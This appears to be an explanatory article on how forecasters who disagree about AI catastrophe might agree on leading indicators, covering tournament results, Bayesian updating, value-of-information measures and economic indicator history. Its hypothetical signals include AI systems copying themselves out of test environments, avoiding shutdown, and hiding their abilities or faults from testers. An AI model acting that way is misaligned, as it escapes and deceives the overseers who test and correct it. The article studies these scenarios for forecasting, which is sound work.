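# Leading indicators of AI catastrophe that skeptics and worried experts accept in advance

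## The disagreement and what an early signal would have to do

A leading indicator of AI catastrophe is a measurable trend or event that would tend to come before artificial intelligence (AI) killed a large part of humanity. Well-informed people disagree, often by a factor of a hundred or more, about how likely that catastrophe is this century, and nobody can settle the disagreement by waiting to see what happens. Researchers have therefore started looking for leading indicators. They hope both sides can agree now on an event that would change all of their forecasts if it happened within the next few years, and also if it didn't.

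### How far apart people are

The largest organised attempt to measure the gap was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June through October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 experts in fields that bear on threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions. Over four stages, they made forecasts, argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. The organisers had no way to pay anyone for being right about 2100, so for questions reaching beyond 2030 they rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' answers. They also gave prizes for good written arguments.

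Extinction here means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive, and catastrophe means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median AI expert gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 3% chance and AI-caused catastrophe a 12% chance. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% for extinction and 2.13% for catastrophe. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes these figures from The Economist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. It also found that people who gave high numbers for AI tended to give high numbers for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so some of the gap probably has little to do with AI itself.

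The medians don't show most of the spread in individual forecasts of AI extinction. Without the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of forecasts ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

These numbers are judgments, not measurements. About 42% of the experts, against 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has worried about AI for years, and roughly half of the experts dropped out before the end. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages and changed the examples. Experts and superforecasters are presumably less sensitive to such changes, but nobody has shown by how much. FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, conceded in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*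 (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

Four years later the range of estimates is no narrower, and far more people have heard of it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was resigning from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives in a post that drew over 110 million views. Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave at least 10% and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%,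 Elon Musk at around 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10–25% and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, gives no figure but thinks such an outcome is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

These figures are not directly comparable. Some of these people mean extinction, others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, and their time frames differ or are missing. Hinton says that all such numbers, including his own, are wild guesses.

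FRI's surveys at least hold the question fixed. In May and June 2026 it asked a standing panel of AI experts about the same kind of catastrophe, more than 10% of people dying within five years, with AI as the direct cause. The median expert's answer for 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. (The AI experts of 2022 said 12%, but they were a different set of people and answered without the scenarios, so this is no evidence that experts have calmed down.)

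Here, the concerned camp means people who put the chance of AI catastrophe this century at roughly 10% or more, and the skeptical camp means those who put it near or below 1%. Many people fall between the two, including the median superforecaster in 2022 on the catastrophe question.

Skeptics can still take AI risk seriously. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) quotes one skeptic who wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another who saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity. Expected-value arithmetic supports them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) does not know how worried to be, but he points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the risk by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide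 an extra $10,000 among the various threats, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

So the camps disagree less about policy than about probability, at least when the policy would sacrifice little. Even a 1% chance of catastrophe easily justifies research and testing. But halting the most advanced AI development would certainly give up large benefits, so whether the risk is 1% or 25% could well decide whether a halt is justified. Such a halt is no longer a fringe demand. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

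### Why waiting and arguing do not settle it

The usual way to find out who forecasts well, which comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, is to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline, and wait. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that this is a poor plan when the forecast is that everyone will die. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say the field has slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies" for the long-run outcome.

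Humanity surviving to 2100 would do little to settle the disagreement. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by then at 10% puts the chance of survival at 90%, so if humanity survives, the forecast of a skeptic who said 0.1% will look only slightly better. Governments also have to decide what to do about AI long before 2100.

That leaves argument, which the tournament tested about as thoroughly as anyone has. Participants exchanged millions of words over several months and were offered money for persuading each other, but *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports minimal convergence. Poor conditions for debate may explain this, since participants later complained of slow comment threads, thin replies and too many questions to cover. But when FRI ran a more intensive exchange with a smaller group in 2023, the two sides still hardly changed their views. Karger told Rodriguez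 and Harris that people in that project spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments by the end. He said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) give a less flattering explanation. They write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants weighed clues as ideal reasoners do, but is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they are in less danger of being proved wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. This evidence is indirect and concerns only the worried camp.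 It doesn't show that the worried participants were wrong, and skeptics aren't obviously free of the same habit.

An onlooker also can't simply side with whoever has the better record, because the Forecasting Research Institute later found, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and views of long-term risk. Experts and superforecasters often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years while disagreeing about extinction. If both camps expect much the same near future, most of what happens in it won't change their views, so a useful signal has to be something that at least one camp would find surprising.

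### Indicators, cruxes and resolutions

Economists sort indicators by when they move relative to the economy. Where builders need a permit before they start on a house, permits are a leading indicator, because they tend to fall months before the wider economy does. Employment is a coincident indicator, because it falls more or less together with the economy. The average time that jobless people have spent out of work is a lagging indicator, because it keeps rising after a recovery has begun.

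Both camps need a leading indicator of AI catastrophe, because a lagging one, such as a count of the dead, would come too late to serve as a warning. The analogy with economics weakens here, since economists can check building permits against many past recessions, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet. Any claim that a signal would precede one therefore rests on argument, and the camps may not accept the same argument.

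The *ultimate question*, written U, is the long-run question in dispute. In the 2026 FRI survey, U is whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. A *crux*, written C, is a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's forecast of U. Whether AI progress by 2030 is rapid or slow looks like a crux for the median expert on FRI's panel, who forecasts U at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Both figures are *conditional forecasts*, meaning probabilities given on the assumption that some other event has happened.

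In FRI's rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, but people could argue for years over whether a given system does. An *operationalisation* turns an idea like "rapid progress" into a question with a definite answer by fixing the exact wording, threshold, deadline and judge. *Resolution* means settling that question as yes or no under the stated rules.

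Whether an event settles a forecast can depend heavily on the question's wording. The panel also gave a median estimate of 50% for the chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Under FRI's rules this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models, though many people would say it should.

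A crux for one person may not be one for another, and even a shared crux may not bring two people closer to agreement. After the 2022 tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour broadly had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%. The same people's earlier median for extinction caused by AI was 0.225%. The experts, only about twenty of them, went from 2% to 6%. Both groups' estimates rose, but the gap between them widened from about 1.8 to 5 percentage points.

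### Four requirements for a shared signal

To be useful to both camps, a signal must arrive early and be measurable. Both camps must also say beforehand how they would update on it, and neither can be free to reinterpret it afterwards. Each of these conditions is easy to meet on its own, but meeting all four at once is hard, partly because they conflict with one another.

An early signal has to arrive while there is still time to act. Smaller disasters are natural candidates, and Harford suggests that modest, observable losses of money or life may be informative about larger ones. In FRI's version, the smaller disaster is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. An event that someone already expects can't raise their forecast of anything else very far, so the mere fact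 that such a disaster had occurred by 2050 would probably persuade few superforecasters. A much larger disaster would surprise them more, but it would also be closer to the catastrophe everyone wanted to be warned about.

Tetlock's method already covers the requirement of measurability, and the episode of the June directive illustrates its drawback. Strict wording gives a clear answer, but sometimes to a slightly different question from the one people cared about, and wording loose enough to keep the original question invites disputes over the answer.

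To say in advance how they would update, each person has to give two estimates of the risk, one if the signal appears and one if it doesn't. People tend to give only the first. But anyone who would be more worried if an AI system did some dangerous thing by 2030 ought to be at least slightly less worried if 2030 passes without it. These advance statements also substitute for the historical record that economists have and AI forecasters lack. They show that both camps expected the signal to be informative before either knew whether it would appear, though not that the signal actually precedes catastrophe.

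The ban on later reinterpretation is probably the hardest to enforce, given what Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect about how people treat evidence when no one can prove them wrong. Suppose the agreed signal is an AI system copying itself out of a test environment. If it happens, a skeptic can say the testers engineered it. If five years pass without it, a concerned researcher can say that a capable system would hide the ability. Either reply might be correct, so it makes sense for the two camps to settle, while writing the question, whether a staged test counts and what would count as evidence of hiding. A dated, public statement can then show when someone has changed their position, but it can't make them believe the number they wrote down.

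## The mathematics of a signal that informs both sides

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Once the two camps have agreed on a signal, fixed its wording and promised not to reinterpret it, the rule determines how far each person should move. Two people who apply it can interpret the signal in exactly the same way and still end up further apart.

### One signal, two forecasts

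Bayes' rule is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% forecast corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. To revise a forecast of catastrophe, *U*, multiply its odds by the signal's likelihood ratio:

$$\text{new odds of } U = \text{old odds of } U \times \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid U)}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{not } U)}$$

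The top of the fraction is the hit rate, the chance of seeing the signal if catastrophe is coming. The bottom is the false-alarm rate, the chance of seeing it if catastrophe is not coming.

Suppose a signal has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which are invented and rather generous figures. The likelihood ratio is 8. If the signal appears, a concerned person who starts at 20% goes from odds of 0.25 to odds of 2, or a forecast of 66.7%. A skeptic who starts at 0.1% goes to 0.79%. If the deadline passes without the signal, both people multiply their odds by 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22, so both forecasts fall.

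| | Concerned person | Skeptic | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 | 250 |
| Signal appears | 66.7% | 0.79% | 65.9 | 250 |
| Signal doesn't appear | 5.3% | 0.02% | 5.2 | 250 |

When the signal appears, the gap in percentage points more than triples. But the concerned person's odds are 250 times the skeptic's in every row, because each update multiplies both people's odds by the same number. Logarithms turn that constant ratio into a constant difference, so the gap in *log odds* never changes.

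Percentage points are more useful for deciding whether to halt AI development, since the expected loss is proportional to the probability. Log odds are better for measuring how much evidence separates two people. Here, if only the skeptic saw signals of this strength, it would take between two and three of them to bring the skeptic to the concerned person's starting point.

The skeptic can reasonably stop at 0.79%. The 10% false-alarm rate is the chance of an alarm when no catastrophe is coming. The share of alarms one should expect to be false also depends on how likely one thought catastrophe was before the alarm. The skeptic, who thought it very unlikely, should expect about 99 in 100 alarms to be false, while the concerned person should expect one in three.

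Two people can interpret a signal the same way and still disagree. Their odds move closer together only if the signal has a larger likelihood ratio for the skeptic than for the concerned person, which means they interpret it differently. If the ratio is the same for both, the gap between their percentages can close only if both forecasts approach 0% or both approach 100%.

### What people can expect to think later

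Let $p$ be someone's forecast of U today and $q$ the chance they give to a crux C resolving yes. Write $p_1$ for the forecast they would hold after a yes and $p_0$ for the forecast after a no. The laws of probability require that

$$p = q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0$$

A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Anyone who expects their forecast to rise on average already has a reason to raise it now. The concerned person above gives the signal a 24% chance of appearing, so their average later forecast is 24% of 66.7 plus 76% of 5.3, or about 20, which matches their forecast today.

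This limits the chance a skeptic can give to a large rise in their own forecast. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Even that requires their forecast to fall to zero in every other case. Rosenberg and colleagues, who ran FRI's 2023 exchange between skeptics and worried experts, give this limit as one reason near-term questions explained so little of the disagreement. The limit is tighter for more confident skeptics. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster at one in a million, who can give at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to ever reaching 0.1%.

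One skeptic in the 2023 project applied the rule to their own forecast of 0.000001%. They thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their number, almost certainly upwards. They then thought "maybe that means my forecast is too low" and raised it tenfold.

Worried people can consistently assign a much higher probability to being reassured. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% can expect, with about 80% probability, that their estimate will fall to 2% or lower, provided that it rises close to 100% in nearly all other cases. So if a few quiet years reassure most worried people, their original forecasts may still have been sensible.

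The rule also determines how much people should lower their estimates of catastrophe when a warning event doesn't happen. The less likely the event was, the less they should lower them. For example, if an event has a 1% chance of happening and would raise a skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, its absence should lower that estimate only to about 0.09%.

This rule applies only to a person's expectations about their own forecast. They can still expect someone else's forecast to move in a particular direction. The skeptic thinks the signal in the table has about a 10% chance of appearing, and so expects the concerned person's forecast to fall from 20% to 11.5% on average. The concerned person expects the skeptic's forecast to rise from 0.1% to 0.21% on average. Both can want the test because each expects it to move the other's forecast closer to their own. Rosenberg and colleagues use the same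 idea to look for possible bets, by combining one camp's probability of C with the other camp's planned updates.

In practice, researchers ask people for $P(U)$, $P(C)$ and $P(U \mid C)$, and work out the fourth number:

$$P(U \mid \text{not } C) = \frac{P(U) - P(C)\,P(U \mid C)}{1 - P(C)}$$

If the answer is negative, the three forecasts can't all be right. The 2023 project asked participants to revise such sets and discarded the six, out of 647, that stayed impossible. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* instead treats inconsistency as information. Its example is an expert who starts at 10%, thinks through a related event, and finds that the new numbers imply 13%. That approach seems right for helping someone think, but the usual formulas for scoring questions assume the forecasts are consistent.

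### How much an answer is worth

Forecasters often grade themselves with a logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever then happened. Someone who forecasts $p$ and believes it expects to score $p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$. This is a negative number, and its size is the *entropy* of the forecast, a standard measure of uncertainty:

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Entropy is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Before learning the answer to C, a person has uncertainty $H(p)$. Afterwards they have $H(p_1)$ with probability $q$ and $H(p_0)$ with probability $1-q$. The value of information, VOI, is the expected fall:

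$$\text{VOI} = H(p) - q\,H(p_1) - (1-q)\,H(p_0)$$

It is also how much the person expects their own logarithmic score on U to improve. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to grade the cruxes that language models propose.

FRI's reports write VOI differently, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a new forecast is from an old one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p) = p_1\log\frac{p_1}{p} + (1-p_1)\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p}$$

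Splitting the logarithms turns the right-hand side into $-H(p_1) - p_1\log p - (1-p_1)\log(1-p)$. We do the same for $p_0$ and average the two results with weights $q$ and $1-q$. Because $p_1$ and $p_0$ average to $p$, the terms in $\log p$ and $\log(1-p)$ add up to $H(p)$, so the average equals the VOI formula above.

The two versions match only on average. If a forecast rises from 20% to 28%, its entropy goes up, since 28% is nearer to 50%, and yet the person has plainly learned something. The KL divergence is positive in that case and the fall in entropy is negative. (A footnote in McCaslin and colleagues equates the two for a yes answer alone, which is a slip.)

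Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a good question. A forecaster puts U at 20% and gives a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she would go to 28%. By the formula for the fourth number, she would otherwise go to 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, the three entropies are 0.2173, 0.2575 and 0.1887, so

$$\text{VOI} = 0.2173 - 0.35 \times 0.2575 - 0.65 \times 0.1887 \approx 0.0045$$

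That number means little on its own. The best possible question is U itself, whose answer would remove all her uncertainty and be worth 0.2173. Dividing the first number by 0.2173 gives the *percent of maximum VOI*, which is 2.08% here.

That is low, but typical of the questions that ranked highest among the concerned participants. For this forecaster, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6 if the abilities appear and 0.74 if they don't. The invented signal in the table, with a ratio of 8, would give someone at 20% about 38% of the maximum, far more than the real questions did.

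Scores from different studies must also be in the same logarithm base before they can be compared. FRI's published figures are consistent with base 10, while Dai and colleagues use base 2, which measures information in bits. Multiplying FRI's numbers by 3.32 converts them to bits, so 0.0045 becomes 0.015 bits. The code in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* computes scores in base 10 but mistakenly labels them as bits. Scores given as a percent of maximum are the same in any base.

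Stating a signal's value as a share of its maximum possible value is also the fairer way to compare the camps. The maximum is 0.24 for someone who gives catastrophe a 25% chance but only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, who is already nearly sure it won't happen. In absolute terms, the invented signal is worth 140 times as much to the person at 20% as to the skeptic, but as a share of each person's maximum, it is worth 38% to the person at 20% and 17% to the skeptic.

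Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. That is reasonable for measuring surprise. But the second move changes expected deaths by thirty times as much, so a high VOI doesn't show that an answer would matter much for policy.

### Cruxes and red flags

A likelihood ratio measures how strong a signal is once it has appeared, but not how likely it is to appear. Value of information (VOI) depends on both, so the two measures can rank the same questions in opposite orders.

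A second, hypothetical signal with a hit rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 0.01% has a likelihood ratio of 100. If it appears, the concerned person's estimate rises from 20% to 96% and the skeptic's from 0.1% to 9%. But the concerned person gives it only a 0.2% chance of appearing, so its VOI for that person is about 0.6% of the maximum, compared with 38% for the signal with a ratio of 8.

An event like this is a *red flag*, meaning that it would sharply raise someone's forecast if it happened, however unlikely it is. People asked to name a crux often seem to name a red flag instead. McCaslin and colleagues asked interviewees for events at least 10% likely to occur, but noticed that they still tended to propose dramatic, improbable ones.

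Red flags are still worth listing, because a government that wants to know when to intervene needs a list of alarming events, including improbable ones, and watching for them may take few resources. But they are unlikely to settle an argument by 2030, because most likely none will occur and nobody will change their forecast much.

Combining signals can make an indicator more informative, but the best way to combine them depends on whom the indicator is for. Suppose two signals each have an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and are independent once we know whether catastrophe is coming. An indicator that requires both has a 64% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, while one that accepts either has rates of 96% and 19%. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, each design provides about 44% of the maximum possible information. For the skeptic, requiring both provides 29%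 and accepting either provides only 18%, because someone who expects nearly all alarms to be false gains most from reducing false alarms. The independence assumption is generous, since AI systems that fail one safety test will probably tend to fail others.

None of these numbers measures a causal effect. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a risk forecast conditional on new AI regulation can go up even if the forecaster thinks regulation reduces risk, because governments may pass such laws only after something has gone badly wrong. Most of their participants seem to have forecast this way, treating C as evidence about the world in which it happened. That approach is right for an indicator, but it would be a mistake to use the same numbers to choose policies.

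### Will the answer bring two people closer?

VOI is about one person. The value of discrimination, VOD, is about two, and it needs a measure of how much they disagree. FRI's measure adds together what each would gain, in logarithmic score, by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. For two people at $a$ and $b$, that is

$$D(a,b) = \mathrm{KL}(a \,\|\, b) + \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, a) = (a-b)\left(\log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{b}{1-b}\right)$$

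The right-hand side is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds, so the measure combines the two scales from the table.

VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement they should expect once C resolves:

$$\text{VOD} = D(a,b) - \big[\,w\,D(a_1,b_1) + (1-w)\,D(a_0,b_0)\,\big]$$

The subscripts mark each person's forecast after a yes and after a no, and $w$ is a compromise between their two probabilities of C. It is the square root of the product of their odds, converted back to a probability. C is a *convergent crux* if VOD is positive, which means it should bring the pair closer on average, and a *divergent crux* if VOD is negative. Dividing VOD by the initial disagreement gives a percent of maximum, as with VOI.

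Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate an almost perfect convergent crux with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob, and the question of whether AI will cause "transformative" economic growth by 2030. Alice puts the probability of extinction from AI at 1% and of such growth at 1%. Bob puts extinction at 40% and growth at 44%. Both would raise their extinction estimates to 90% if the growth happened. If it didn't, Alice would lower hers to about 0.1% and Bob would lower his to about 0.7%.

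In base 10, their initial disagreement is 0.39 × 1.82, or 0.710. A yes answer would reduce it to zero, and a no answer would reduce it to 0.005. The compromise probability of growth is 8.2%, so the expected disagreement after the answer is 0.0048. VOD is therefore 0.705, or 99.3% of the maximum.

This works because Alice and Bob agree about what the growth would mean but disagree about whether it will happen, so nearly all of their disagreement about extinction comes from their disagreement about the economy in 2030. Unfortunately, the two sides in the 2022 tournament more or less agreed about how likely the indicators were and disagreed about what they would mean for extinction.

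The signal with a likelihood ratio of 8 also counts as a convergent crux. Its VOD for the concerned person and the skeptic is 25% of the maximum, although the ratio of their odds stays at 250 whether or not the signal appears. All the convergence comes from the likelier outcome, in which the signal doesn't appear and both forecasts fall towards zero. So a positive VOD doesn't mean that the two will settle on a forecast between their current ones, and the institute's report makes the same point about its own best convergent question.

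Much also depends on the compromise probability of the signal, which neither person believes. Using their own probabilities instead, the skeptic expects the gap to shrink from 19.9 points to 11.4, while the concerned person expects it to shrink only to 19.8.

The institute's clearest divergent crux shows the same dependence. The question was whether several well-known safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. The concerned participant in one pair put the risk at 30%, and would move to 15% if the researchers did this and to about 34% if they didn't. The skeptic's estimate wouldn't change either way. The concerned participant gave the event a 20% chance, and at that probability the expected gap between the two stays the same, as the expected-forecast rule requires. The skeptic gave it a 1% chance. The compromise between their probabilities is just under 5%, which puts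 most of the weight on the outcome in which the concerned participant becomes more worried, so the expected disagreement rises by 10%. Almost all of that increase comes from the skeptic's doubt that the researchers would change their minds.

Percent of maximum VOD is a share of $D$, so converting it to percentage points takes care. Rosenberg and colleagues expect another pair, who began 22.7 points apart, to be 21.48 points apart after the question resolves. They seem to have applied the 5.35% fall in $D$ directly to the gap. Averaging the two possible gaps instead gives about 21.7 points, a slightly smaller reduction.

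### When the same evidence drives people apart

Several theorems imply that rational people should end up agreeing, and the disagreement about AI is a poor fit for the assumptions behind them.

Robert Aumann proved that people must hold the same forecast if they have identical priors (the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence) and common knowledge of each other's rationality and current forecasts. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic for practical disagreements. In the AI dispute, for example, skeptics tend to start from how slowly the world usually changes, while worried experts tend to start from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived.

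David Blackwell and Lester Dubins dropped that assumption in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). They proved that two people can start with different probabilities and still converge, as long as they agree on which events are possible. If both watch the same endless stream of evidence and update by Bayes' rule, their forecasts of everything still to come will, with probability one, grow arbitrarily close.

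Each of those conditions is a problem here. If the seven tournament participants who answered exactly zero meant it literally, no evidence could ever change their minds. The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes. If catastrophe were coming, someone who started at 0.1% would have to see five independent signals in a row, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, to rise above 90%. With a ratio of 1.6, as in the institute's example, it would take about twenty. Governments don't have an unending stream of evidence, and the catastrophe might happen before the two sides agree.

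Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz identified a deeper difficulty in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016). The standard results on learning about a fixed hypothesis assume that people know how often a signal appears if the hypothesis is true and how often if it is false. Suppose instead that they are unsure of those rates, and that thousands of tests have shown everyone that 30% of AI systems misbehave. How much this should change a person's mind depends on how much more likely they think a 30% rate would be if catastrophe were coming than if it were not. If one person thinks it would be four times as likely and another thinks it would be equally likely, further tests won't resolve their disagreement, because the tests only measure the 30% more precisely.

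Acemoglu and colleagues show that even slight uncertainty about the rates can cause substantial lasting disagreement. Whether it does depends on how much probability people leave for the rates being far from where they expect. If that probability falls off slowly, as in a power law, substantial disagreement can survive unlimited evidence, even as the uncertainty shrinks towards zero. Lasting disagreement shrinks along with the uncertainty if the probability falls off as fast as in a bell curve. For AI there is no past record from which to learn the rates, so the assumption that everyone knows them is hard to defend.

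In all these cases, two people who share a likelihood ratio update their beliefs in the same direction. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp explain in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) how rational people can update in opposite directions. They use probability networks to represent the possible relations between a hypothesis and data. If the hypothesis alone determines how likely the data are, two people who agree on those probabilities must update in the same direction. If a third factor also affects the data, and they disagree about that factor, the same observation can move them in opposite directions. An experiment in the paper suggested that people tend to update in the directions this analysis predicts.

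Growth is a plausible example. The imaginary Alice and Bob agreed on what transformative growth would mean, but the institute's real participants split almost evenly over whether such growth by 2070 would make catastrophe more or less likely. Some thought it would show that people can control powerful AI, and others thought it would bring dangerous AI closer.

A clean safety report works the same way if AI systems might hide their abilities from testers. Suppose both people accept these invented chances of a clean report:

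| | Catastrophe is coming | Catastrophe isn't coming |
|---|---|---|
| Systems don't hide | 20% | 80% |
| Systems hide | 95% | 60% |

The bottom row assumes that dangerous systems would hide nearly all their faults, while harmless ones would show some ordinary faults. The concerned person thinks there is a 90% chance that dangerous systems hide their faults, and the skeptic thinks there is a 10% chance. A clean report then raises the concerned person's forecast from 20% to 26% and lowers the skeptic's from 0.1% to 0.035%, without either person making a mistake.

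The expected-forecast rule still applies, so anyone who becomes more worried after a clean report must become less worried after a bad one. In this example, a bad report lowers the concerned person's forecast from 20% to 7.6%, and a skeptic can fairly ask whether that person would be reassured. A few concerned participants in the 2023 project did hold a similar view. They reasoned that if testers found dangerous abilities by 2030, it would show that testing works.

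The two people could also first try to find out whether systems hide. If researchers established that they don't, a clean report would have a likelihood ratio of 0.25 for both people. If researchers established that they do, the ratio would be about 1.6 for both, and the skeptic too would have to treat a clean report as mildly bad news.

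## How economists build and test leading indicators

How much a signal should change anyone's mind depends on its hit rate and its false-alarm rate, and nobody has measured either for AI catastrophe. Economists can estimate both for recessions and currency crises because they have past cases to count. They have been building leading indicators since the 1930s, and much of what they have learned is how easily an indicator can seem more reliable than it is.

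### Picking series by their record

In May 1938, during a sharp American slump, two economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the private body that dates US recessions, published a guide to spotting the next recovery. In *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, Mitchell and Burns (1938) examined 487 monthly and quarterly statistics, including pig iron output and orders for oak flooring, to see which tended to turn upwards before business as a whole.

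They first had to date past recoveries. They took tentative dates from the trade and financial press, compared them with the turning points in the available statistics, and moved each date near the middle of the cluster of turning points. When they were unsure which of two low points marked the turn, they generally chose the later one. They admit in a footnote that this choice makes leads more common than lags. So part of an indicator's apparent lead can come from how researchers dated the outcome.

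Their ideal indicator would meet five conditions:

- It would cover at least half a century.
- It would turn a fixed interval before every recovery, preferably six months, and a fixed interval before every recession.
- It would move smoothly, so that any change of direction meant something.
- Its swings would be large enough to recognise, and would hint at the size of the coming change.
- Its connection with business activity would give some reason to expect the pattern to continue.

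No series met all five criteria, so Mitchell and Burns accepted series that were roughly consistent. They counted a series as leading if it had turned up before at least two-thirds of the recoveries it covered. They also kept series that lagged just as reliably, or that usually turned within three months of the recovery. Seventy-one series qualified, and they marked 21 as the most trustworthy.

When hundreds of series are screened this way, some can pass by luck. Many of them went back only to the First World War, which might mean five recoveries, so a series had to lead at four or five of them to pass. If a coin toss decided whether a series led at each recovery, it would pass about 19% of the time. If all 487 series had behaved that way over five recoveries each, about 91 would have passed, more than Mitchell and Burns kept. Their actual list was presumably much better, because they also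 had economic reasons to expect many of the patterns. But the arithmetic shows why they wanted half a century of data, and why a good score alone is weak evidence when someone has searched a large pool for it.

Even a real pattern can stop holding. Railway purchases had once risen well before recoveries, but by 1938 they no longer did. Car production had become a useful indicator by then, though no list would have included it thirty or forty years earlier. Mitchell and Burns told readers to keep revising their lists of indicators as the economy changed. That is sensible for a forecaster, but awkward for skeptics and worried experts who want to fix the rules in advance.

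### From many series to one number

In the spring of 1929, American building permits rose sharply because builders in New York City were rushing to file plans before a new law limited the height of apartment houses and hotels. Outside New York, permits fell substantially. Mitchell and Burns used this case to show why an analyst should break a series into its parts instead of trusting mechanical smoothing. They also thought it unsafe to rely on any one series, since even the best sometimes moved erratically.

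A composite index averages several series so that a random error in one of them matters less. If ten components had independent random errors of the same typical size, the typical error in their average would be about a third as large. Real components share some of their errors, so averaging helps less.

The best-known composite is the Leading Economic Index of the Conference Board, a business research group. It has ten components (Conference Board, 2026). Three measure new orders, one for consumer goods and materials, one for capital goods other than defence equipment and aircraft, and one from a survey of purchasing managers. Two come from the labour market. These are factory working hours and new claims for unemployment insurance, where a rise in claims lowers the index. The others are building permits, stock prices, an index of credit conditions, consumers' expectations, and the gap between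 the interest rate on ten-year government bonds and the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve targets. *Conference Board Leading Economic Index May 2025* (2025) gives the index's typical lead over turning points as around seven months.

The Conference Board's *Calculating the Composite Indexes* sets out the arithmetic. For most components, the calculation starts from the change since the month before:

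$$x_t = 200 \times \frac{X_t - X_{t-1}}{X_t + X_{t-1}}$$

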